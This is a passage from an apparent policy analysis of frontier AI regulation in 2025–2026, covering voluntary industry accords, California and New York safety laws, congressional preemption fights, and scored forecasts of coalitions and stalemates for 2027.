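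So far this follows the prediction closely. The government couldn't compel anyone, and it scaled back its request until the companies were comfortable. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the result. Anthropic and OpenAI had to change little, because they had let the Commerce Department test models before release since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this voluntary arrangement, had warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

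Ten days after the signing, the government used an existing choke point, export controls. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later, a Commerce Department export directive banning foreign users forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the worldwide outage at 18 days. The models came back on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

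OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The reported terms of the June order did not require this.

The government settled the framework's details in early August but didn't publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether a company that joined could also share models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press says the trigger for a review might be a published number or a classified assessment of what a model can do.

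Because the framework is secret, it can't have a public list of signatories, and a coder can't compare its text with anyone's position. A Just Security contributor, writing in the week of the signing, thought the order was a solid foundation but was weakened because it didn't bind anyone. The later critics complain that it binds companies without a law. Both criticisms hold, since the order created no duty, but the export directive, issued under older powers, showed that refusing could have serious consequences.

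### What the threat of law adds

The June episode suggests that companies concede more when threatened than when asked. OpenAI accepted a limit on its release that went well beyond anything it had signed. In the earlier calculation, the developer at 15 accepted up to 45 when it feared a law at 60, and the same reasoning applies when a developer fears a directive that could take its best product off the market for weeks.

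But the directive hit Anthropic, which had cooperated with government testing for longer than almost anyone and had praised the June order. If cooperating doesn't protect a company, the government's threat gives it less reason to sign anything and more reason to seek informal approval before each release. OpenAI's staged launch looks like that kind of caution.

The AI Act was already law when the Code was written, so the drafters could ask for detailed measures and still get most of the large developers to sign. The Code is also the only one of the four texts that a large Western developer publicly refused to sign. Four texts are too few to prove that legal pressure made the difference, especially since the Code also had ten months of expert drafting and the accord was one page.

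The threat behind the September accord is the hardest to judge. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), so the White House wasn't threatening a new law. Pressure came from elsewhere. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes mounting calls for tighter guardrails. A company that expects Congress or the states to act can also use a promise to make a law look unnecessary.

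### Convergence or low cost

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Code, by August 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
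| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" in this table means only that a company isn't on the list. xAI was days old when the White House announced the first commitments, and an American accord was never likely to include Mistral. Nothing shows whether the White House asked Microsoft or Amazon to sign in September.

Three companies signed everything, although they disagree widely on blocking releases, preemption and open weights, so their signatures are very weak evidence of what they want. Meta's record is more useful because the company refused the Code in July 2025 but signed the accord 14 months later. One explanation is that it had come to accept outside checks.

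The wording of the two texts makes that doubtful. The Code calls for outside evaluators of the riskiest models but allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include an external auditor with no such exception. So Meta refused the text that was looser on outside checks and signed the stricter one. The obvious difference is that the Commission can fine a company for breaking the law behind the Code, while nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. Meta's objections to the Code also covered much more than outside evaluation, so the risk of fines isn't the whole explanation, but it is the better one.

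The Seoul commitments are the strongest case on the other side. Signing required nothing of companies that day, yet more than half of those without a framework then wrote one. This suggests that such a promise can still change what a company does if it specifies a document and a date. The September accord reportedly specified neither.

Signatories also disagree about what they have agreed to. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei wants a law to follow, and Sacks treated the matter as settled. Giving every signatory the same score on outside testing would hide that difference. It is safer to enter the signature as a minimum score of 20 for all six, and to change a company's score only when it gives something up to keep the promise, such as by delaying a release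 because its auditor objected.

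## Tested on United States legislation

By the November 2026 election, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress had passed none. The United States legislation adds repeated failure, which the earlier tests lacked because both EU disputes ended in a law and the voluntary commitments needed no votes. In the table, the decisive veto player is the actor whose refusal stopped the attempt, or whose consent the attempt needed last.

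| Attempt | Supporters | Opponents | Decisive veto player | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | State senator Scott Wiener, Elon Musk, SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor Newsom | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| Ban on state AI laws | Senator Ted Cruz, House Republican leaders, White House, TechNet | Democrats, Senator Marsha Blackburn, 17 Republican governors, Anthropic | Any four Republican senators | The Senate struck it 99 to 1, July 2025 |
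| SB 53, California | Wiener, Anthropic | Trade associations; OpenAI in part | Newsom | Newsom signed it, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores, safety groups | Technology investors and trade associations | Governor Kathy Hochul | Hochul signed a weaker version, December 2025 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Three House members from each party | Safety groups, some Democrats | House Republican leaders | The sponsors reworked its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act |
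| FRONTIER Act | The same six members | Opponents of preemption | House Republican leaders | In committee since July 2026 |
| Senate talks | Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar; OpenAI | Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic, both in part | 41 senators, or the president | No bill by late October 2026 |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Warner and other Democrats | Cruz | Any one senator | Cruz blocked it, September 2026 |

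### Why governors signed transparency laws

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out the largest models, so that objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

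Strictness better explains why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't impose a duty of care. Each bill's "safety duties" score is the average of its scores on frameworks, outside testing and blocking releases. SB 1047 gets about 52 (65, 50 and 40) and SB 53 about 18 (50, 5 and 0). California had no frontier law before, so the reversion point was 0, and a governor should accept anything up to twice his own position. The two decisions therefore place Newsom somewhere between 9 and 26.

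That range comes from the decisions it explains, so it proves nothing about them. However, earlier evidence came from a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto, whose March 2025 draft report put transparency first.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53 in June 2025. It barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. New York governors can make their signature conditional on amendments that the legislature agrees to pass later. Governor Hochul used this power to rewrite much of the bill to resemble SB 53, and the top fine fell to $3 million. The veto formula assumes that a governor can only accept or refuse a bill. Because Hochul could also change it, the law ended up close to what she wanted rather than at the strictest version she would have accepted.

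Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, and a simple majority was enough to pass a bill. The companies also had little reason to fight hard, because the largest had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. States can pass more than transparency rules, though, since Illinois kept outside evaluation.

### The ban on state laws

The ten-year ban on state AI laws was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. No later federal attempt had this procedural advantage. Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so they could lose three senators and still win.

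Under the Senate version of the ban, states could draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of the states' broadband funding at risk. Cruz argued that the ban would help small businesses, but CFO Dive reported that 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican dissenters in the Senate worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

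Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz under which the ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. States would have had to show that those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which could have undone the exemptions. Axios (2025) reported that the deal collapsed within about two days. Blackburn joined Cantwell and two other senators in proposing to strike the ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1, and only Thom Tillis voted against it, according to Inside Privacy.

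Once the ban was certain to lose, a vote to keep it had no purpose, and Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Scoring senators from that vote would put nearly all of them at 0 on preemption, although Cruz was still asking for it a year later. The previous week's negotiations are much better evidence of senators' positions.

The weighted mean does badly here. The House majority and the White House backed a ban with no federal rules in its place, which scores 100. Cruz's version scores perhaps 80, since a state could keep its laws by giving up the money. Senate Democrats were at about 0. With equal weights the forecast is 70, but the outcome was 0.

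### Three offers of federal rules

The ban gave its opponents nothing in return for state laws. The bills of 2026 offered federal safety duties.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

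Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption clause.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, said in Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he had backed the draft in order to get "a better bill". It is stricter than the draft in several ways, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

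- A developer counts as large if it has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have escaped the June draft but not this bill.
- Large developers need a yearly audit. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also give a government-licensed evaluator access to their records at any time.
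- The commerce secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

No other federal body could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would limit the White House, which had issued its export directive against Anthropic six weeks earlier.

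The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether the clause also covers existing laws, because the summary names the three existing state laws as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

In the Senate, Klobuchar said in July that she and Majority Leader Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. They were working with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Reuters obtained the terms, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could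 block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

### What each side would gain and lose

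The Senate text never became public, so the FRONTIER Act has to represent the trade. It scores about 55 on safety duties (65, 50 and 50) and 50 on preemption. If no bill passes, existing law stays in place. That law, made up of state laws and voluntary federal testing, scores about 30 on safety duties (50, 35 and 5) and 0 on preemption.

The table shows how many points closer to or further from its own position each actor would end up. The numbers in brackets are the actor's positions on safety duties and preemption, in that order. The positions of the White House and the companies come from the earlier score tables, and those of the senators are judgements based on their public statements.

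| Actor | Gains | Loses | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House (15, 80) | An end to state frontier rules, +50 | Accepts stricter duties, −25 | +25 |
| Cruz (40, 80) | An end to state frontier rules, +50 | Accepts slightly stricter duties than he wants, −5 | +45 |
| OpenAI (45, 50) | One national standard, +50; duties closer to its own proposals, +5 | Nothing | +55 |
| Anthropic, if it considers the duties strong (65, 45) | Stricter duties, +25; a national standard, +40 | Nothing | +65 |
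| Anthropic, if it doesn't (65, 0) | Stricter duties, +25 | State laws as a backstop, −50 | −25 |
| Cantwell and like-minded Democrats (70, 0) | Stricter duties, +25 | State laws, −50 | −25 |

One row of the table, OpenAI's, can be checked against news coverage. It shows one of the largest gains, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate talks.

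The net figures are based on the assumption that everyone cares equally about both issues, which is unlikely. Under this bill, Democrats give up 50 points on preemption and gain 25 points on safety duties. They should accept if a point of safety is worth more than two points of preemption to them, and the White House should accept if it is worth less than two to the president. Some ratio of preemption to safety would suit both sides if Democrats care more about safety duties, relative to preemption, than the White House does, and they very probably do. The simple model therefore predicts a deal.

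### Why the talks stalled

The talks produced no deal, and on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said that negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The model leaves out doubts about enforcement. Preemption takes effect as soon as the president signs, but the federal duties depend on a Commerce Department that answers to a president who had called fears about AI a "hoax". Suppose Democrats think there is a 70% chance that the department will enforce the duties, and that otherwise nobody will. The expected value of the duties is then 0.7 × 55, or 38.5, which is only 8.5 points above what state laws provide. Democrats would be conceding nearly six points of preemption for each point of safety, up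 from two. If the chance of enforcement is below about 55%, they would be giving up state laws for federal duties that they expect to provide less safety.

Cantwell's demands fit, though no senator put it in those terms. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak and that she wanted independent testing. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, though only the commerce secretary could suspend a model.

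Republicans distrusted the Commerce Department for a different reason. Cruz objected to concentrating authority there because a Democratic president might control it by 2029, and he wanted to give "independent judges" a role. Stan found that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic's objections also concerned who would hold power. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that the company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and opposed giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The first request would raise the bill's score on frameworks and the second would lower its score on blocking releases. These changes roughly cancel out on the averaged scale, so the map would show little or no disagreement. To represent a negotiation over enforcement, the map needs separate scores for who tests, who decides and who can appeal.

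Anthropic probably wasn't the decisive obstacle. It has no vote, and the senators had reported a standstill three weeks earlier. Even with Anthropic's support, the bill would have needed 60 senators and Trump's signature. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The White House has a net gain from the trade in the table, so either Trump dislikes safety duties more than the equal weights imply, or he expected his task force to get rid of state laws in court while conceding less.

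The Senate was also short of time. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess in order to concentrate on child safety. Senate Republicans were then trying to combine AI rules with the Kids Online Safety Act (Duball, 2026), which added another set of disputes. The public record doesn't support the idea that Democrats stalled because they expected to win in November, since they were the ones who tried to pass a bill in September.

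State legislatures kept working in the meantime, which also changes the terms of a federal deal. A Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months set Anthropic against Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If such laws raised the reversion point on safety duties from 30 to 40, the FRONTIER Act would offer Democrats only 15 points in exchange for the same 50. Democrats would then want a federal deal less, while the companies that dislike the state laws would want one more.

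### The bill with 45 days of access

Warner's bill took the opposite approach to the 2025 ban, proposing safety duties without preemption. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, follow safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The June executive order had asked for 30 days of access and let companies decline.

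On 29 September, the day six technology executives signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he opposed the board's power and the bill's failure to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The bill had a drawback and no benefit for anyone who wants preemption, so the map's prediction was correct in this case.

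The attempt is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the bill, because a sponsor often uses unanimous consent to make an opponent object in public. In an ordinary vote, 47 Democrats would have needed 13 Republicans to join them. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article the same day, but there was no sign of 13 Republicans who would vote for the bill.

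Narrower bills had trouble too. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed only that companies be able to switch off their own systems. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

### Would positions from early 2025 have predicted this?

SB 1047 had already failed by early 2025, which leaves seven attempts to test. A coder working that March could have predicted SB 53 from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the experts' draft report. The RAISE Act was harder to predict because Hochul had said little about frontier AI, but a coder who assumed that she would follow Newsom would have been right.

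The map clearly fails on the proposed ban on state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted preemption in early 2025, and Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers. A map with one row for Senate Republicans would have wrongly forecast that the ban would pass. Anthropic's opposition became news only while Congress was considering the budget bill, in Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. But Tennessee had passed its law against copying a person's voice in 2024, so Senator Blackburn's interest in protecting that law could have been identified beforehand. The map needed separate rows for the few Republicans whose states had AI laws to protect.

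For the four federal attempts of 2026, early positions correctly predict a stalemate, because they show no bill that both 60 senators and the president would prefer to existing law. Assuming that nothing ever passes gives the same answer, and it is right in five of the seven cases overall. The map is right in six if its guess about Hochul counts. This is a small margin, especially since the coder already knows the results.

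Anyone predicting from the early positions would also have expected the wrong dispute. In March 2025 the dispute was over whether Congress should regulate frontier models at all. By September 2026 the Republican majority leader was negotiating over a power to block them, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more oversight. Anthropic's Mythos model and the hacking incidents came between those dates. After Anthropic held the model back, Warner told Raw Story, in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that he wasn't sure every company would have been as responsible. According to IAPP, a large part of the reason for the Senate bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction.

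An analyst who reran the early-2025 map with a serious hacking incident would probably have raised the salience of testing for everyone, and so overestimated it for most Republicans. Thune phoned Klobuchar about a "path forward" on the evening the technology executives appealed for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But three days later, Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch, according to several of them.

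## Coalitions and stalemates to expect in 2027

The midterms changed who drafts AI bills much more than who can block them. Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Donald Trump keeps the veto. Senate Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, according to a 19 November letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto.

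### The map in December 2026

The table combines scores from the earlier sections with some new ones for Congress. The Senate Democrats' score on frameworks is based on Senator Mark Warner's September bill, and their score on preemption is based on Maria Cantwell's stance. Most of their other scores are based on the positions of Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader. Van Hollen's plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, stronger export controls and shutdown mechanisms (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

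The House Democrats' scores come mainly from an outline of the SAFE AI Act, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. The Senate Republicans' scores come from Ted Cruz, except on chips. None of these people speaks for a whole party, so the congressional rows are the least reliable in the table.

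| Actor | Power | Frameworks and incident reports | Outside testing | Blocking releases | Liability | Preemption | Limits on open weights | Chip controls | International rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House | 70–100 | 15 | 25 | 5 stated, 35 in practice | – | 80 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Senate Democrats | 60–90 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 85 | – |
| House Democrats | 60–90 | 65 | 55 | 50 | – | 5 | – | 80 | – |
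| Senate Republicans | 50–85 | 40 | 40 | 40 | – | 80 | – | 80 | – |
| OpenAI | 15–45, all developers together | 60 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 50 with a federal law, 15 without | 20 | – | 30 |
| Anthropic | As above | 75 | 65 public, 50 draft bill | 55 public, 35 draft bill | 25 | 45 with a strong federal law, 0 without; 55 draft bill | 50 | 85 | 40 |
| Google | As above | 25 (2025) | – | – | – | 60 (2025) | 15 | – | – |
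| Meta | As above | – | 20 | – | – | 75 (2025) | 5 | – | – |
| Nvidia | 15–45 on chips | – | – | – | – | – | 10 | 10 | – |
| Catastrophic-risk groups (2025) | 5–25 | – | – | 85–100 | – | 5 | – | – | 95 |
| European Commission (2024–2025) | 20–60 in the EU | 75 | 40 | 50 | 45 | – | 25 | – | 40 |
| China (2023–2025) | – | 30 | 60 | 80 | – | – | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The next table gives forecasts based on the map. The probabilities are judgements that start from the scores, not results of a formula. Where the veto column lists "president and 41 senators", either can stop a bill.

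| Objective | Pattern | Who holds the veto | Forecast | By | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frameworks and incident reports | Agreement | Each state's governor; president and 41 senators for a federal law | A fourth state makes developers publish safety frameworks | 31 Dec 2027 | 85% | Only California, New York and Illinois have such a law |
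| Outside testing | Coalition across parties, but a stalemate with the president | President and 41 senators | No federal law requires outside testing before release | 31 Dec 2027 | 80% | Such a law passes |
| Blocking releases | Stalemate | President and 41 senators | No new federal law lets officials block or suspend a frontier model | 31 Dec 2027 | 90% | Such a law passes |
| Liability | Stalemate | President and 41 senators | No federal law creates or removes liability for catastrophic AI harm | 31 Dec 2027 | 90% | Such a law passes |
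| Preemption | Stalemate | President and 41 senators | No federal law overrides state frontier safety laws | 31 Dec 2027 | 85% | Such a law passes |
| Limits on open weights | Cross-cutting coalition against limits | President, who also controls the Commerce Department | No federal rule stops American developers from publishing weights | 31 Dec 2027 | 90% | Congress or an agency adopts one |
| Chip controls | Cross-cutting coalition for controls | President, but only by vetoing the whole defence bill | A ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China becomes law | 31 Jan 2027 | 80% | The defence bill passes without the ban, or hasn't passed |
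| International rules | Stalemate | Each government, for itself | The United States and China sign no binding treaty on frontier AI | 31 Dec 2027 | 97% | They sign one |

Six of these forecasts are for no change, which is usually a safe prediction in Washington. The forecasts on frameworks and chips are more likely to be wrong, so they will be a better test of the map.

### Agreement on frameworks and incident reports

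OpenAI, Anthropic, the European Commission and both groups of Democrats score between 60 and 75 on frameworks. Some Republicans are close to them. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the SAFE AI Act's Republican co-author, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The FRONTIER Act, which also has Republican sponsors, would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

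The parties agree mainly because existing law already requires most of this. A company that has written a framework to comply with California's law loses very little if Massachusetts requires one too. Google's score of 25 predates that law, which now requires more of Google than the score reflects.

A fourth state law is much more likely than a federal one because the president can't veto state laws. The map places the White House at 15, so it would have no reason to sign a federal framework law unless it also got preemption of state laws.

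There is still no agreement on what counts as an incident. CSIS found that governments and US states disagree on key definitions and on scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation. The EU already has this problem, because the AI Act's reporting duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Two actors could both score 60 on this objective and still disagree about whether either case had to be reported.

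### Chips and open weights divide the usual allies

Microsoft and Anthropic were allies on chips in 2025 but opponents on open weights in 2026, and Nvidia opposes Anthropic on both.

The coalition for chip controls includes people who agree on little else. In July the Republican senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). In September Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and other Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

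Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the three chip bills to the defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200s that China can already buy.

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the measures. Beijing also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). If the ban becomes law anyway, Nvidia's power on chips belongs in the lower half of its range.

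Trump could still stop the ban, but only by vetoing the whole defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He vetoed one in December 2020, over other provisions, and Congress overrode him. A late change to the text is a more realistic danger, perhaps to help a trade deal when Trump and Xi meet in Miami. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. If it includes a generous waiver for the Commerce Department, the forecast would be correct but the ban would change little.

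On open weights, Anthropic is still the only company in the table that scores above 20, and the White House sides with the other companies. Senators who want strict rules often like open models too. In his letter, Hickenlooper asks for outside evaluators and raises the possibility of a ban on recursive self-improvement, but he also wants to promote "competition and open-source innovation". China also scores 5, but nothing suggests that it acts together with the others, so it isn't part of their coalition. Opponents of limits also have the easier task, because developers can keep publishing weights unless a new rule stops them.

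### The stalemate over blocking power and preemption

Democrats want a federal power to stop dangerous models, and Republicans want to override state laws, so a trade looks possible. The FRONTIER Act was an attempt at one, but bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also let states pass stronger protections, with the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling". Its preemption score is about 5, compared with 50 for the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors have published only an outline and are still asking for comments.

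The table shows net gains from both bills, calculated as before, with equal weights on the two issues. "Democrats" means Cantwell and those who agree with her.

| Bill | Safety duties | Preemption | White House | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | 55 | 50 | +25 | −25 |
| SAFE AI Act outline | 57 | 5 | −22 | +22 |

On each issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a deal again depends on the two sides having different priorities. Suppose Democrats would concede two points of preemption for each point of safety they gained, and the White House would concede one point of safety for each point of preemption it gained. A bill with the SAFE AI Act's duties could then pass with a preemption score anywhere between 27 and 54. A preemption clause that expired after three years, like the one in the June draft that Roll Call described, might score about 35.

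Both parties' distrust of the Commerce Department, which weighed on the Senate talks, makes that range smaller.

Narrowing the preemption clause has already split its opponents. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risks, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The clause leaves states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Secure AI Now, a safety group quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the "strongest federal frontier bill to date". But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

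The most likely exception to the stalemate is a narrow bill on shutdowns. In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The government could also order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Moran has since joined Don Beyer, a co-author of the SAFE AI Act, and another Democrat in launching a House caucus on AI safety (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). So a cross-party coalition exists in the House, but it is small.

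### Federal testing before release: a worked forecast

If Congress does nothing, testing stays at about 35, which reflects voluntary federal testing and the outside evaluation that Illinois requires. The terms of the federal testing are still secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a joint letter asking for the review process to be made public, and another group has sued to get the documents, according to IAPP.

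The forecast uses the middle of each power range, and the salience scores are judgements. The Democrats' scores are high partly because more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Those scores could be too high, because the question didn't separate concern about AI safety from anger about electricity bills. The developers' position averages the scores for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's draft bill. The safety groups' score of 80 is a guess, because the map has no score for them on testing.

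| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President | 25 | 85 | 30 | 2,550 |
| House majority | 55 | 75 | 60 | 4,500 |
| Senate majority | 65 | 75 | 70 | 5,250 |
| Senate minority | 40 | 67.5 | 40 | 2,700 |
| Developers, together | 40 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Safety groups, together | 80 | 15 | 80 | 1,200 |

The weighted mean is 52, almost the same as the plain average of 51. A law at that level would make outside tests compulsory for a few named dangers. The forecast moves by up to ten points when the weights change:

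| What varies | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, across each actor's full range | 48 | 55 |
| Salience, by 20 points either way | 46 | 57 |
| Both | 42 | 60 |

The president would not sign any of these outcomes into law. Trump is at 25 and the reversion point is 35, so he prefers no law to anything above 35. The lowest forecast is 42, so the prediction is a stalemate whatever the weights.

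The president's position matters far more. Trump would have to move from 25 to about 43 to accept a law at 50. If he moved to 45, he would accept a law of up to 55. The stalemate would also hold if Trump's score were off by 10 points. If the estimated reversion point were 10 points too high as well, a weak law of up to 45 could pass.

The Senate is a smaller obstacle. With 56 seats, Democrats need only the four most willing Republicans, and Josh Hawley has already called for mandatory testing. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

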